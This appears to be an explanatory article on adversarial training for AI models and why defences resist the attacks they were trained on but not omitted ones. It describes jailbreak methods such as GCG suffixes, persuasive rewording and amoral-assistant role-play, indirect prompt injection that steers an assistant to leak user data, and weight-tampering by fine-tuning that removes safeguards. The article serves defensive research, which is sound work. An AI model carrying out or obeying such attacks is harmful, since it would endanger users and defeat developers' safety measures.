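# Defences trained on some attacks and not others: why an omitted attack can become the main weakness

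## Attacks, defences and the training mixture

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attempts to make AI models fail, and of ways to make models withstand them. Developers commonly harden a model by attacking it during training and teaching it the right response to each attack. Nobody can train on every attack, so developers have to choose which to include. The hardened model often resists the attacks it was trained on but fails against another, sometimes nearly as badly as it did before the training.

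Four kinds of attack recur in the research, and they differ in what the attacker gets to change.

The first attacks studied on neural networks used altered images. In the textbook example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda with a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and an image classifier labelled the result a gibbon. The pattern changed no pixel by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example.

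*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt that gets past a language model's safety training and draws out harmful text. One well-known example asks the model to play an amoral assistant with no filter. This prompt is still in the test set of *TERM* (2026), a jailbreak defence.

Prompt injection plants instructts where a model will read them. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in outside material that an application fetches while working for a user. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to send the user's private data elsewhere. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas jailbreaks are usually written by the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that such attacks worked against Bing's chat service and code-completion tools.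 *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) lists theft of private information and malicious instructions that spread to further content among the likely harms.

Tampering with a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, requires no clever prompt. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with ordinary refusal training, on 541 conversations in which the assistant goes along with harmful requests. The share of their jailbreak test prompts that worked rose from 14.7% before the tampering to an average of 72.5% across five versions of the attack.

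### Attacks, families and threat models

An attack is a procedure that searches for an input, or a change to the model's weights, that makes the model fail. The word covers the whole search, not only the prompt or picture it produces. This matters because a longer run of the same search can find failures that a shorter run misses.

An attack family is a group of attacks that change the same thing in a similar way, such as by adding character strings or rewording a request persuasively. The boundaries between families are a matter of convention, so whether a defence has been trained on a given family depends partly on how the families are defined. *TERM*'s test set has seven jailbreak families, one of which consists of a single algorithm. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) sorts attacks into five families, tests them on seven models, and notes that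 few studies compare families under controlled conditions.

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, can access and can change, and what resources the attacker has. The official terminology of the US standards institute NIST, set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge, as well as by the type of system and the stage of its life cycle. In Tamirisa and colleagues' threat model, for example, the attacker wants to remove a safeguard, has a full copy of the weights, can change them by fine-tuning, and has the resources for about 500 training steps but far too few to build a model from scratch. They exclude jailbreak prompts from their study.

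Attackers usually have one of three levels of access to the target model. They may have no access and work on a substitute model, they may be able to send queries and read the replies, or they may have the model's parameters. With the parameters, they can compute gradients, which give the direction of change in the input that raises the model's error fastest.

Many studies use the same few attacks. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, tested 33 language models against 18 attack methods, including the six text attacks from GCG to human-written jailbreaks.

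| Attack | What it does | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | Shifts every pixel of an image at once, in a single step. | Gradients |
| PGD (projected gradient descent) | Shifts the pixels in many small steps and stays within a fixed limit. | Gradients |
| GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) | Adds a string of characters to the end of a request and optimises it until the model starts to comply. | Gradients |
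| PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts) | Has a language model reword the request using known techniques of persuasion. | Sending a prompt |
| PAIR | Has an attacker model reword the request repeatedly in the light of the target's replies. | Queries |
| TAP | Does the same along a branching tree of rewordings. | Queries |
| AutoDAN | Starts from handwritten jailbreak templates and evolves them with a genetic algorithm. | Output probabilities |
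| Human-written jailbreaks | Insert the request into templates that people have circulated online. | Sending a prompt |
| Continuous attacks | Shift the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model, usually to values that match no real text. | Model internals |
| Fine-tuning attacks | Retrain the weights on data that the attacker picks. | A copy of the weights |

### From the worst case to a list of attacks

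Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against itself so that it learns to withstand them. In an early practical version, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits using clean and FGSM images, weighted equally, and kept generating new attacks as the network changed. Its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Three years later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the problem that such training tries to solve:

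$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \, W_{\theta}(x,y), \qquad W_{\theta}(x,y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

In the formula, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ is the population that both come from, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make to the input. For images, Mądry and colleagues mostly used the set of all changes that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. For each input, the attacker finds the allowed change that raises the loss the most, which gives the worst-case loss $W_{\theta}(x,y)$. The developer then looks for weights that keep the average worst-case loss low.

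The formula is appealing because it does not depend on any particular attack. If the developer could solve the inner problem exactly, and the loss were near zero everywhere, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ would fool the model, however the attacker found it.

Developers can only approximate the inner maximum in practice, though for images the approximation can be decent. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Prompts are harder to search. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (word fragments), so a ten-token suffix allows about $10^{51}$ possibilities. Rewordings also have no agreed limit because, as Mazeika and colleagues point out, a jailbreaker may send anything, whereas an image attacker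 must preserve the picture's meaning. The search is also slow. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes 20 minutes to produce one test case on a model with 7 billion parameters.

So developers replace the worst case with a training mixture, the set of attacks they use in adversarial training together with the share they give to each. Write $a_1, \dots, a_K$ for the attacks, $a_k(x)$ for the altered input that attack $k$ produces, and $w_k$ for its share, with the shares adding up to one. Training then pushes down the left-hand side of

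$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, L(\theta, a_k(x), y) \;\le\; \max_{k} L(\theta, a_k(x), y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

A low average loss over the training mixture does not rule out a high loss on one attack in it, particularly one with a small share. Even a low loss on every attack in the mixture does not limit the loss under other changes the attacker is allowed to make. Any protection against those changes has to come from how the model happens to generalise.

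For language models, the principle of the mixture stays the same, but the loss usually has several parts. One makes the harmful answer less likely, another makes a refusal more likely, and a third preserves ordinary usefulness. One version of *MIXAT* (2025), a jailbreak defence, uses a mixture of 45% PAP rewordings, 10% GCG suffixes and 45% plain harmful requests, with a continuous attack on top of each. The mixture for *AttentionSwitch* (2026) contains plain harmful requests, human-written templates and GCG, although the defence held up about as well with only one of the three. Mixtures also differ in when the attacks are generated. A static mixture uses attacks that the developer prepared in advance against the original model, while a dynamic one generates new attacks against the model as it changes, which takes more compute.

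The same scheme applies to tampering, except that the attack changes the weights $\theta$ instead of the input $x$. For their biosecurity safeguard, Tamirisa and colleagues trained against six simulated fine-tuning attacks, minimising the average loss after the attacks. They then tested the trained model against 26 attacks.

Those 26 attacks are an evaluation suite, the set of attacks that testers run against the finished defence. Testers choose the suite separately from the training mixture, so the two may differ. *MIXAT*'s suite, for instance, includes PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks, none of which appear in training. The usual score for each attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of test cases on which it succeeds. If a judge finds harmful answers in 30 of 200 cases, the ASR is 15%. A stricter score, the union success rate (ALO-ASR, for "at least one"),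 is the percentage of cases on which at least one attack in the suite succeeds.

Transfer occurs when training a model on some attacks makes it more robust to a different one. This is distinct from a "transfer attack", which attackers build on one model and use on another. Researchers can measure transfer with a leave-one-out test, in which they train on all attack families or datasets except one and test on the one they held back.

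### Four failures that look alike

An attack can get past a trained defence in testing for at least four different reasons, which call for different repairs, but reports of these failures tend to sound the same.

A developer may omit an attack from the training mixture even though the declared threat model covers it. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2, a defence built on the open model Mistral 7B, against GCG alone. GCG then succeeded on 5.5% of test cases and TAP on 60.8%. TAP was an omitted attack because the benchmark's threat model let the attacker send any prompt. A natural next step is to try adding TAP, or a similar attack that needs less compute, to the mixture.

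A defence can remain weak against an attack in its training mixture if the training version of that attack was weak. FGSM and PGD can search the same set of allowed changes to an image, but FGSM takes one step and PGD takes many. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed rather than to find the best change. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images with a large limit on the size of the change, the networks learned to handle that narrow range of images but showed no robustness to PGD. With a smaller limit, the two attacks found similar images, and FGSM was a reasonable substitute. A checklist of attacks would not distinguish these cases, because both networks trained on gradient attacks within the right limits. The same caution applies to language models. The version of *MIXAT* that trained on GCG ran it for a fifth as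 many steps in training as in testing. The remedy for this kind of weakness is a stronger search during training, since adding a new family of attacks would not fix it.

An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence being tested. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which such attacks got past most existing guardrails. While Tamirisa and colleagues were developing their own defence, their testers found a two-stage fine-tuning attack that broke earlier versions of it. After this attack, a model whose defence had been trained without it answered 58.7% of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing and 70.5% for the undefended model. They then added the attack to the training mixture, which deals with that attack but doesn't show whether a new one could break the revised defence.

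"Adaptive" describes how the attacker arrived at an attack, so an adaptive attack can also be omitted from the developer's list of training attacks, as this one was at first.

Last, the attack may lie outside the threat model, as fine-tuning did for R2D2. The attacker in HarmBench may read a model's weights but changes only the prompt. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned R2D2 on harmful conversations, the ASR in their jailbreak tests rose from 25.0% to 78.3%. This is a real danger for anyone who releases the weights, but it is not evidence that R2D2 fell short of its stated aim, and adding more jailbreaks to the training mixture would be an odd response to it.

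The boundary between omitted and out-of-scope attacks still deserves some suspicion, because a developer can redraw the threat model after seeing the results to exclude an attack they had omitted. Tamirisa and colleagues openly excluded jailbreaks. Before any tampering, their refusal model had a jailbreak ASR of 31.4%, against 14.7% for the ordinary Llama model, and they say that this figure was not their priority. That is fair under their threat model, but a company planning to offer the same model as a public chatbot would need a different one, in which those jailbreaks would count as omitted attacks.

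## Two experiments that left one attack out

Suppose testers run seven attacks against a finished defence. Six fail, and the seventh succeeds on a fifth of the test cases. The seventh may succeed because the developer never trained on it. It may also be the strongest of the seven, or the training may be too weak to stop it even if it were included. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to train the model again with the seventh attack included and everything else unchanged, then run all seven attacks against both versions.

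Write $s_j(M)$ for the ASR of attack $j$ on a model trained with mixture $M$, and $M+k$ for the same mixture with the omitted attack $k$ added. The effect of the omission on attack $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = s_j(M) - s_j(M+k)$$

If $\Delta_k$ is well above zero, leaving out attack $k$ made the model weaker against $k$. If $\Delta_j$ is also close to zero for every other attack in the suite, the damage is confined to $k$. Testers who run only attack $k$ against the two models can measure $\Delta_k$, but they can't tell whether the model is weaker against other attacks too. They also need the undefended model's score on $k$ to see how much protection against $k$ the training gave without including it.

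The two runs always differ in more than the new attack, because adding it means either displacing something else in the mixture or training for longer. The displacement matters little if the new attack takes up a tenth of the mixture, but more if it takes up a third. Training is also partly random, so a careful developer would repeat both runs several times.

Few developers compare a defence trained on a particular attack with the same defence trained without it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) observes that many adversarial training methods for language models are built around a single attack and rarely tested for transfer. Two papers report this comparison, one for jailbreaks and one for tampering with weights. In both, it is a side experiment run to improve a defence.

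### MixAT with and without GCG

MixAT, the defence in *MIXAT*, trains a model to refuse harmful requests that two kinds of attack have altered at once. Half of the training batches start from PAP rewordings, which draw on 40 persuasion techniques, and the other half start from the plain request. A continuous attack then shifts the prompt's vectors in the direction that most favours a harmful answer. For the reworded half, the set of inputs that training searches is

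$$\{\, x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon \,\}$$

where $R(x)$ is the set of rewordings of request $x$, $\delta$ is the shift and $\epsilon$ is the limit on its size. The search therefore begins at a prompt that is already a jailbreak, where a small shift is more likely to turn up something the model cannot yet handle.

This default mixture contains no GCG suffixes. *MIXAT* compares it with the version that has 10% GCG. Both start from the same models and train for the same number of steps. The suite uses 40 harmful requests, each tried plain and with six attacks, so one request changes a result by 2.5 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each test succeeded.

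| Model and training | Plain request | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | Human-written | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, undefended | 85 | 87.5 | 85 | 97.5 | 90 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT with GCG | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama3-8B, undefended | 25 | 45 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 90 |
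| Llama3-8B, MixAT | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 | 25 |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT with GCG | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, undefended | 15 | 57.5 | 75 | 82.5 | 37.5 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT with GCG | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |

On Zephyr-7B, an open model with no particular safety training, GCG was the most successful attack on the default version, at 12.5%. The only other attack that succeeded was human-written jailbreaks, at 5%. Including GCG in the mixture reduced its success rate to 2.5%. The effect was clearer on Llama3-8B, where GCG's success rate fell from 22.5% to 2.5%, or from nine requests to one.

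Across the three models, GCG succeeded on 16 of 120 requests when training left it out and on 3 of 120 when training included it. Results on the other six tests changed little, with 9 successes in 720 without GCG training and 13 in 720 with it. These models therefore lost some resistance to GCG when training omitted it, but no other loss showed up in this suite. Including GCG makes training take several times as long.

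Omission alone cannot explain why GCG still worked. The default mixture also left out TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks. These four attacks succeeded on 85% to 100% of requests against undefended Zephyr, but on only 0% to 5% after MixAT. Even before GCG was added to the training, MixAT cut its success rate from 85% to 12.5% on Zephyr and from 47.5% to 22.5% on Llama3-8B.

A further run also leaves out part of the training mixture, in this case the rewordings. It uses the same short training schedule on Zephyr, but the model sees only plain requests with continuous attacks on top. PAP then succeeds on 47.5% of requests, TAP on 30% and PAIR on 25%, compared with 0% for all three against the default version. AutoDAN stays at 0%, human-written jailbreaks succeed on 2.5%, and GCG still succeeds on 12.5%. So the continuous attack alone was enough to stop AutoDAN and nearly all the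 human-written jailbreaks, but the rewordings were needed to stop PAP, TAP and PAIR, which all reword the request.

### How firm the MixAT result is

The Zephyr figures are weaker evidence than they look. When *MIXAT* repeated the default training with three random seeds, GCG scored 7.5%, 10% and 12.5%, always above the 2.5% of the version trained on GCG. But the paper also trained ten mixtures without GCG, varying the share of rewordings from 10% to 100%. Their GCG scores ranged from 2.5% to 15%, and three reached 2.5%. On Zephyr, changing the shares of the existing attacks therefore sometimes lowered the GCG score as much as adding GCG to the training did. The fall of eight requests in forty on Llama3-8B is harder to attribute to chance, although the paper repeated its training runs only on Zephyr.

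The storage format of the weights also makes a difference. The main results come from models with weights compressed to four bits each. When *MIXAT* trained and tested a Zephyr model without compression, GCG succeeded on 5% of requests, PAP and TAP on 10%, and PAIR on 12.5%. GCG was no longer the main weakness, and an attack from the training mixture succeeded more often.

The pattern also doesn't hold for every base model. On Qwen2.5-14B, PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests and GCG on 5%, and adding GCG to the mixture lowered both by one request. On Llama3.1-8B, PAIR succeeded on 10% and GCG on 5%. GCG was the most successful attack on the other four of the six models, but one of these, Mistral-7B, is hard to describe as having a single gap in its defences because the defence did poorly overall. GCG succeeded there on 40% of requests, PAIR on 25%, TAP on 22.5% and human-written jailbreaks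 on 10%.

Matched training runs can also show no harm from an omission. *AttentionSwitch* compares runs that differ only in their harmful examples. The defended model rejected 96.58% of attacks on average after training on all three families, 96.44% after training on plain requests alone, 98.32% on human-written templates alone and 97.18% on GCG alone. Averages this high could still hide a weakness to one attack in a large suite.

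### Training on GCG alone, or on rewordings alone

If GCG did well against MixAT only because it is a strong attack, it should do well however the model was trained. We can check this with two narrower defences. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained on GCG alone, keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and keeps improving their suffixes against the model as it learns to refuse them. PAP-AT trains only on PAP rewordings, with no continuous attack. The table compares the two in the tests from *MIXAT* and adds the scores that Mazeika and colleagues reported for R2D2 on HarmBench's 200 standard requests.

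| Test | Undefended Zephyr (*MIXAT*) | PAP-AT (*MIXAT*) | R2D2 (*MIXAT*) | Undefended Zephyr (HarmBench) | R2D2 (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 85 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 83 | 1 |
| PAP | 87.5 | 2.5 | 65 | 31.1 | 20.7 |
| TAP | 85 | 5 | 15 | 83 | 76.5 |
| PAIR | 97.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 70 | 57.5 |
| AutoDAN | 90 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 97.5 | 10.5 |
| GCG | 85 | 55 | 0 | 90.5 | 0 |
| Human-written | 100 | 57.5 | 45 | 83.4 | 5.2 |

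In the *MIXAT* tests, each defence was strong against one attack and weak against the other. GCG never succeeded against R2D2, but PAP succeeded on 65% of requests. Against PAP-AT, PAP succeeded on only 2.5% of requests and GCG on 55%. If one attack were simply stronger, it would have succeeded more often against both defences, so what the model trained on must matter. Neither defence was better overall, because at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests against each.

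On some other models, PAP-AT nearly stopped PAP but had little effect on GCG. On Llama3-8B, PAP's success rate fell from 45% to 2.5%, while GCG's rose from 47.5% to 52.5%. On Llama3.1-8B, PAP's success rate fell from 67.5% to 5%, and GCG's fell from 57.5% to 55%. But PAP-AT largely failed on Qwen2.5-32B, where PAP still succeeded on 35% of requests and human-written jailbreaks succeeded on all of them.

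R2D2 and PAP-AT differ in much more than their attacks, so their mirror-image figures are not a true with-and-without comparison. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 from the base version of Mistral 7B, before any instruction training, while PAP-AT started from the finished Zephyr model. The training lengths also differ, and only R2D2's training regenerated the attacks as the model changed. The comparison is good evidence that the choice of training attack affects where a defence is weak, but it can't show how far R2D2's PAP score would fall if its training included PAP.

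R2D2's HarmBench scores agree with the zero on GCG, but the worst attacks there are TAP at 76.5% and PAIR at 57.5%, with PAP at only 20.7%. In the *MIXAT* tests, PAP is the worst, and TAP and PAIR look nearly harmless. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how successes are counted. HarmBench averages over individual prompts, so a request scores 20% if one of five rewordings works. *MIXAT* used ten rewordings, but each of its scores corresponds to a whole number of requests, which suggests that one success was enough for a request to count as broken. This would help explain why the PAP and human-written figures are higher in *MIXAT*, but not why the TAP and PAIR figures are lower.

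The results also depend on the choice of requests. In a smaller test with 40 harmful requests from another benchmark, XSTest, *MIXAT* reports that PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 87.5% of them, compared with 7.5% of the HarmBench requests. PAIR succeeded against undefended Zephyr on 90% of the XSTest requests, so R2D2's training gave almost no protection from PAIR on these requests.

The three sets of results differ on which rewording attack works best against R2D2, but in each of them at least one succeeds on well over half of the requests. Mazeika and colleagues also found the smallest gains on methods unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP, and suggested that adversarial training may need several diverse attacks. In their tests, training did protect against some omitted attacks. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 97.5% to 10.5% and that of human-written jailbreaks from 83.4% to 5.2%, though neither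 was used in training.

### TAR with and without a two-stage attack

The second with-and-without experiment, by Tamirisa and colleagues, concerns weight tampering. Their 2024 method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), starts with a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal representations of text on a restricted subject. With this safeguard but no further training, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice biosecurity questions was 27.3% before the tampering attacks, close to guessing, and 61.6% on average after them. The questions test expert knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

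The adversarial training comes next. At each step TAR fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, for 64 small steps, and checks at intervals whether the safeguard still holds. It then returns to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would achieve less. The goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\big[\, L_{\mathrm{TR}}(a(\theta)) \,\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\, L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

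Here $a$ is an attack drawn from the training mixture $\mathcal{A}$, and $a(\theta)$ is the model's weights after that attack. $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is low when the model still lacks knowledge of the restricted subject after the attack, and $L_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities before any attack. The two $\lambda$ values balance these aims. TAR treats the attack's change to the weights as a fixed offset, computes the gradient at the attacked weights, and applies it to the original ones. It uses this approximation because calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the end of a 64-step attack would take far too much computation.

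The choice of $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ mattered a good deal. When training pushed up the attacker's error, the model learned to make that error jump in the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding the attacked model for spreading its probability evenly over possible next words. This eventually held the attacker back through the whole simulated attack.

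Four of the six simulated attacks in the final biosecurity mixture fine-tune the model on biology text throughout, and the other two have separate stages for ordinary text and biology text. The table compares training with and without the two-stage attack, the kind that had broken earlier versions of TAR. The last column is calculated from the other two. All figures are accuracy on the restricted questions after tampering, so lower is better for the defender. Random guessing scores 25%, and the undefended model scores 70.5%.

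| Training mixture | Two-stage attacks | All 26 test attacks | The other 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two-stage attack | 58.7% | 44.9% | 43.8% |
| With the two-stage attack | 29.7% | 35.2% | 35.7% |

Two of the 26 test attacks are two-stage attacks. Without two-stage training, the 26 scores add up to 26 × 44.9 = 1,167.4. Subtracting 2 × 58.7 for those two leaves 1,050, or about 43.8 for each of the other 24. With two-stage training, the same calculation gives 26 × 35.2 − 2 × 29.7 = 855.8, or about 35.7 each.

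Adding the two-stage attack therefore lowered accuracy by 29 points under two-stage attacks and by about 8 points under the others. Two-stage attacks recovered about 74% of the accuracy gap between guessing and the undefended model before the change and about 10% after it, while the other attacks went from 41% to 23%. That attack's omission had weakened the defence most against two-stage attacks, as expected, but also against the others. The other attacks account for about three-quarters of the total improvement across the suite because there are so many more of them.

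This differs from the MixAT result, where adding GCG helped only against GCG. One possible reason is that the tampering attacks are much more alike than a GCG suffix and a persuasive rewording. Twenty of the 26 fine-tune the model on the same collection of biology text and differ mainly in technical choices such as the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The added attack also accounts for two of the six attacks in TAR's final mixture, compared with a tenth for GCG in MixAT, so it changes more of the training.

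The attacks used in training began with ordinary text and then moved to biology text, while the test attacks reversed this order and ran for many more steps. The model must therefore have learned something more general than resistance to one fixed sequence. These differences also mean that the experiment strictly measures the effect of adding an attack similar to the test attack, rather than the test attack itself.

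The comparison also gives accuracy after tampering but not the general ability of the two models beforehand. This matters because TAR's resistance reduces general ability. The final biosecurity model scored 54.7% on general-knowledge questions outside the restricted area, while the undefended model scored 67.3%. In a separate test, Tamirisa and colleagues raised the weight on tamper resistance from 1 to 4. Average accuracy after attack fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, but general knowledge also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%. Some of the 8-point improvement on the other attacks could have come from a similar trade-off. That is unlikely to explain the 29-point improvement on two-stage attacks, which is too large and too specific.

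### What "sole weakness" can mean

Llama3-8B with default MixAT comes closest here to having a sole weakness, though GCG is more accurately called its main one. GCG succeeded on 22.5% of the requests, no other test succeeded on more than 2.5%, and adding GCG to the mixture removed most of the gap. But at least one attack succeeded on ten of the 40 requests, and GCG succeeded on only nine of those, so one request resisted GCG but not another attack. On Zephyr, at least one attack succeeded on six requests and GCG on five, so GCG is the main weakness there too.

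The description also depends on the suite, because a weakness to an untested attack stays unknown. *MIXAT* tests two further attacks. BEAST, like GCG, appends optimised text to the request. Its success rate fell from 87.5% on undefended Zephyr to 0% on the defended model, so the weakness to GCG does not extend to every attack of that type. A few-shot attack, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, still succeeded on 8% of cases against the defended Llama3-8B. That is below GCG's 22.5% but above every other attack in the original suite. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarially trained models can still comply with a harmful request when it is simply put into the past tense or translated. *MIXAT*'s suite has no separate test for either.

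How much the weakness matters depends on the attacker's access to the model, because GCG needs gradients from the model under attack. *MIXAT* also reports trying GCG suffixes built on other models against its defended Zephyr and Llama3-8B, and none worked. An attacker who can only send prompts to these models would be unable to exploit most of the measured weakness, unless another search could find similar suffixes without gradients. Anyone with a copy of the weights could exploit it directly.

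Fixing the main weakness also makes a different attack the main weakness. Once TAR's training mixture included the two-stage attack, the model resisted two-stage attacks better than it resisted the other 24 attacks on average. Tamirisa and colleagues then found uneven resistance to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. All six biosecurity attacks in TAR's training change the full set of weights, so training omitted parameter-efficient fine-tuning even though it falls within the declared threat model. The omission is an obvious possible cause of the uneven resistance, but they did not train a version that included this attack, so the omission's contribution is unknown.

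## Why a defence fits the attacks it was trained on

Training moves a model's weights in whatever direction lowers the training loss, and an omitted attack adds nothing to that loss. Any resistance to it has to come as a side effect. A little calculus shows when to expect one. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ down the loss on the mixture, the loss on an omitted attack $o$ changes by about

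$$\Delta L_o \approx -\eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \,(g_o \cdot g_k)$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the average loss on attack $k$ with respect to the weights, $g_o$ is the same gradient for the omitted attack $o$, and $w_k$ is attack $k$'s share of the mixture. The product $g_o \cdot g_k$ is positive when the weight changes that help against $k$ also help against $o$. This tends to happen when the model can use the same feature of the input to resist both. If the two attacks have nothing in common, the product is close to zero and the omitted attack works about as well as before. The product can also be negative, in which case training on $k$ makes the model weaker against $o$.

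### One cue per attack

An invented example shows why a detector may not learn to use a feature that different attacks share. The detector should flag malicious prompts and let ordinary ones through. Every prompt from attack A contains cue a, such as an odd string of characters, and every prompt from attack B contains cue b, such as a role-play opening. Neither cue appears in ordinary prompts. The detector can also pick up signs of harmful intent, but these appear in only 80% of malicious prompts, whatever the attack, and also in 20% of ordinary ones.

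The developer trains on either 100 A prompts and 100 ordinary ones, or 100 prompts from each attack and 200 ordinary ones. The table shows the errors each rule would make on the training data and the share of each attack it would catch.

| Rule | Errors on A data (of 200) | Errors on A and B data (of 400) | A caught | B caught | C caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a | 0 | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
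| Flag a or b | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Flag harmful intent | 40 | 80 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Flag a or harmful intent | 20 | 60 | 100% | 80% | 80% |

On the A data, "flag a" makes no errors and "flag harmful intent" makes 40, so the detector learns to flag cue a. It then catches every A prompt and no B prompts. The intent rule would have caught 80% of B, but it does worse on the only data the developer has. Flagging either cue a or harmful intent also does worse on that data, because it flags 20 ordinary prompts and catches no additional A prompts. "Flag a or b" would also score perfectly on the A data, but cue b never appears there, so nothing in the data favours adding it.

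Once the developer adds B to the training mixture, the detector learns the rule "flag a or b". It then stops A and B but misses every prompt from a third attack, C, which contains neither cue.

The outcome depends on how reliable the narrow cues are. If cue a were missing from more than a quarter of A prompts, "flag a or harmful intent" would make fewer errors than "flag a" alone, assuming the two cues are independent. The detector would then catch 80% of B without having trained on it. The outcome also depends on how many cues the detector can learn. If it could learn only one from the A and B data, it would use intent, which makes 80 errors, rather than a or b, which each make 100. Large networks can learn many cues, so a longer list of attacks may just give them more cues to learn. Researchers have found shortcuts of this kind in real prompt detectors.

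A defence can fit even the size of an attack's changes. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that an image classifier trained on changes of one fixed size became robust only to changes of that size. To avoid this, they had to draw the size at random for each training image.

### The shape of the allowed changes

Two attacks may also search different sets of changes, so that a model could resist everything in one set and still fail in the other. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. One common rule says that no value may change by more than 8/255, or about 0.031. Another limits the total change, measured by its L2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

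$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \tfrac{8}{255} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \;\le\; 0.83$$

The per-value rule allows changes within a box around the image, and the total rule allows changes within a ball. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019) chose the figure of 0.83 in *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* so that the ball has about the same volume as the box.

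Suppose an attacker changes a single value by 0.5. The change has an L2 size of 0.5, so it is inside the ball, but it is outside the box because 0.5 is about 16 times the per-value limit. If the attacker instead changes every value by 8/255, the change is inside the box, but its L2 size is $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, more than twice the ball's radius. Within the ball, only about 700 of the 3,072 values could change by that much.

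Araujo and colleagues proved that as the number of values in an image grows, the share of the box that lies inside a ball of the same volume shrinks towards zero, even though a square and a circle of equal area mostly overlap. For a random point in the box, the squared changes average a third of the squared limit. With 3,072 values and a limit of 8/255, the point's L2 size is therefore almost always close to $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072/3} \approx 1.00$. This is larger than the ball's radius, so nearly all of the box lies outside the ball.

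But attackers don't pick changes at random, so we can't judge a defence by volumes alone. Araujo and colleagues also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images of this size, and attacked them with both versions of PGD. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier still labelled correctly.

| Training | Under PGD with the per-value limit | Under PGD with the L2 limit |
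|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0% | 0% |
| On per-value attacks | 43% | 37% |
| On L2 attacks | 37% | 52% |

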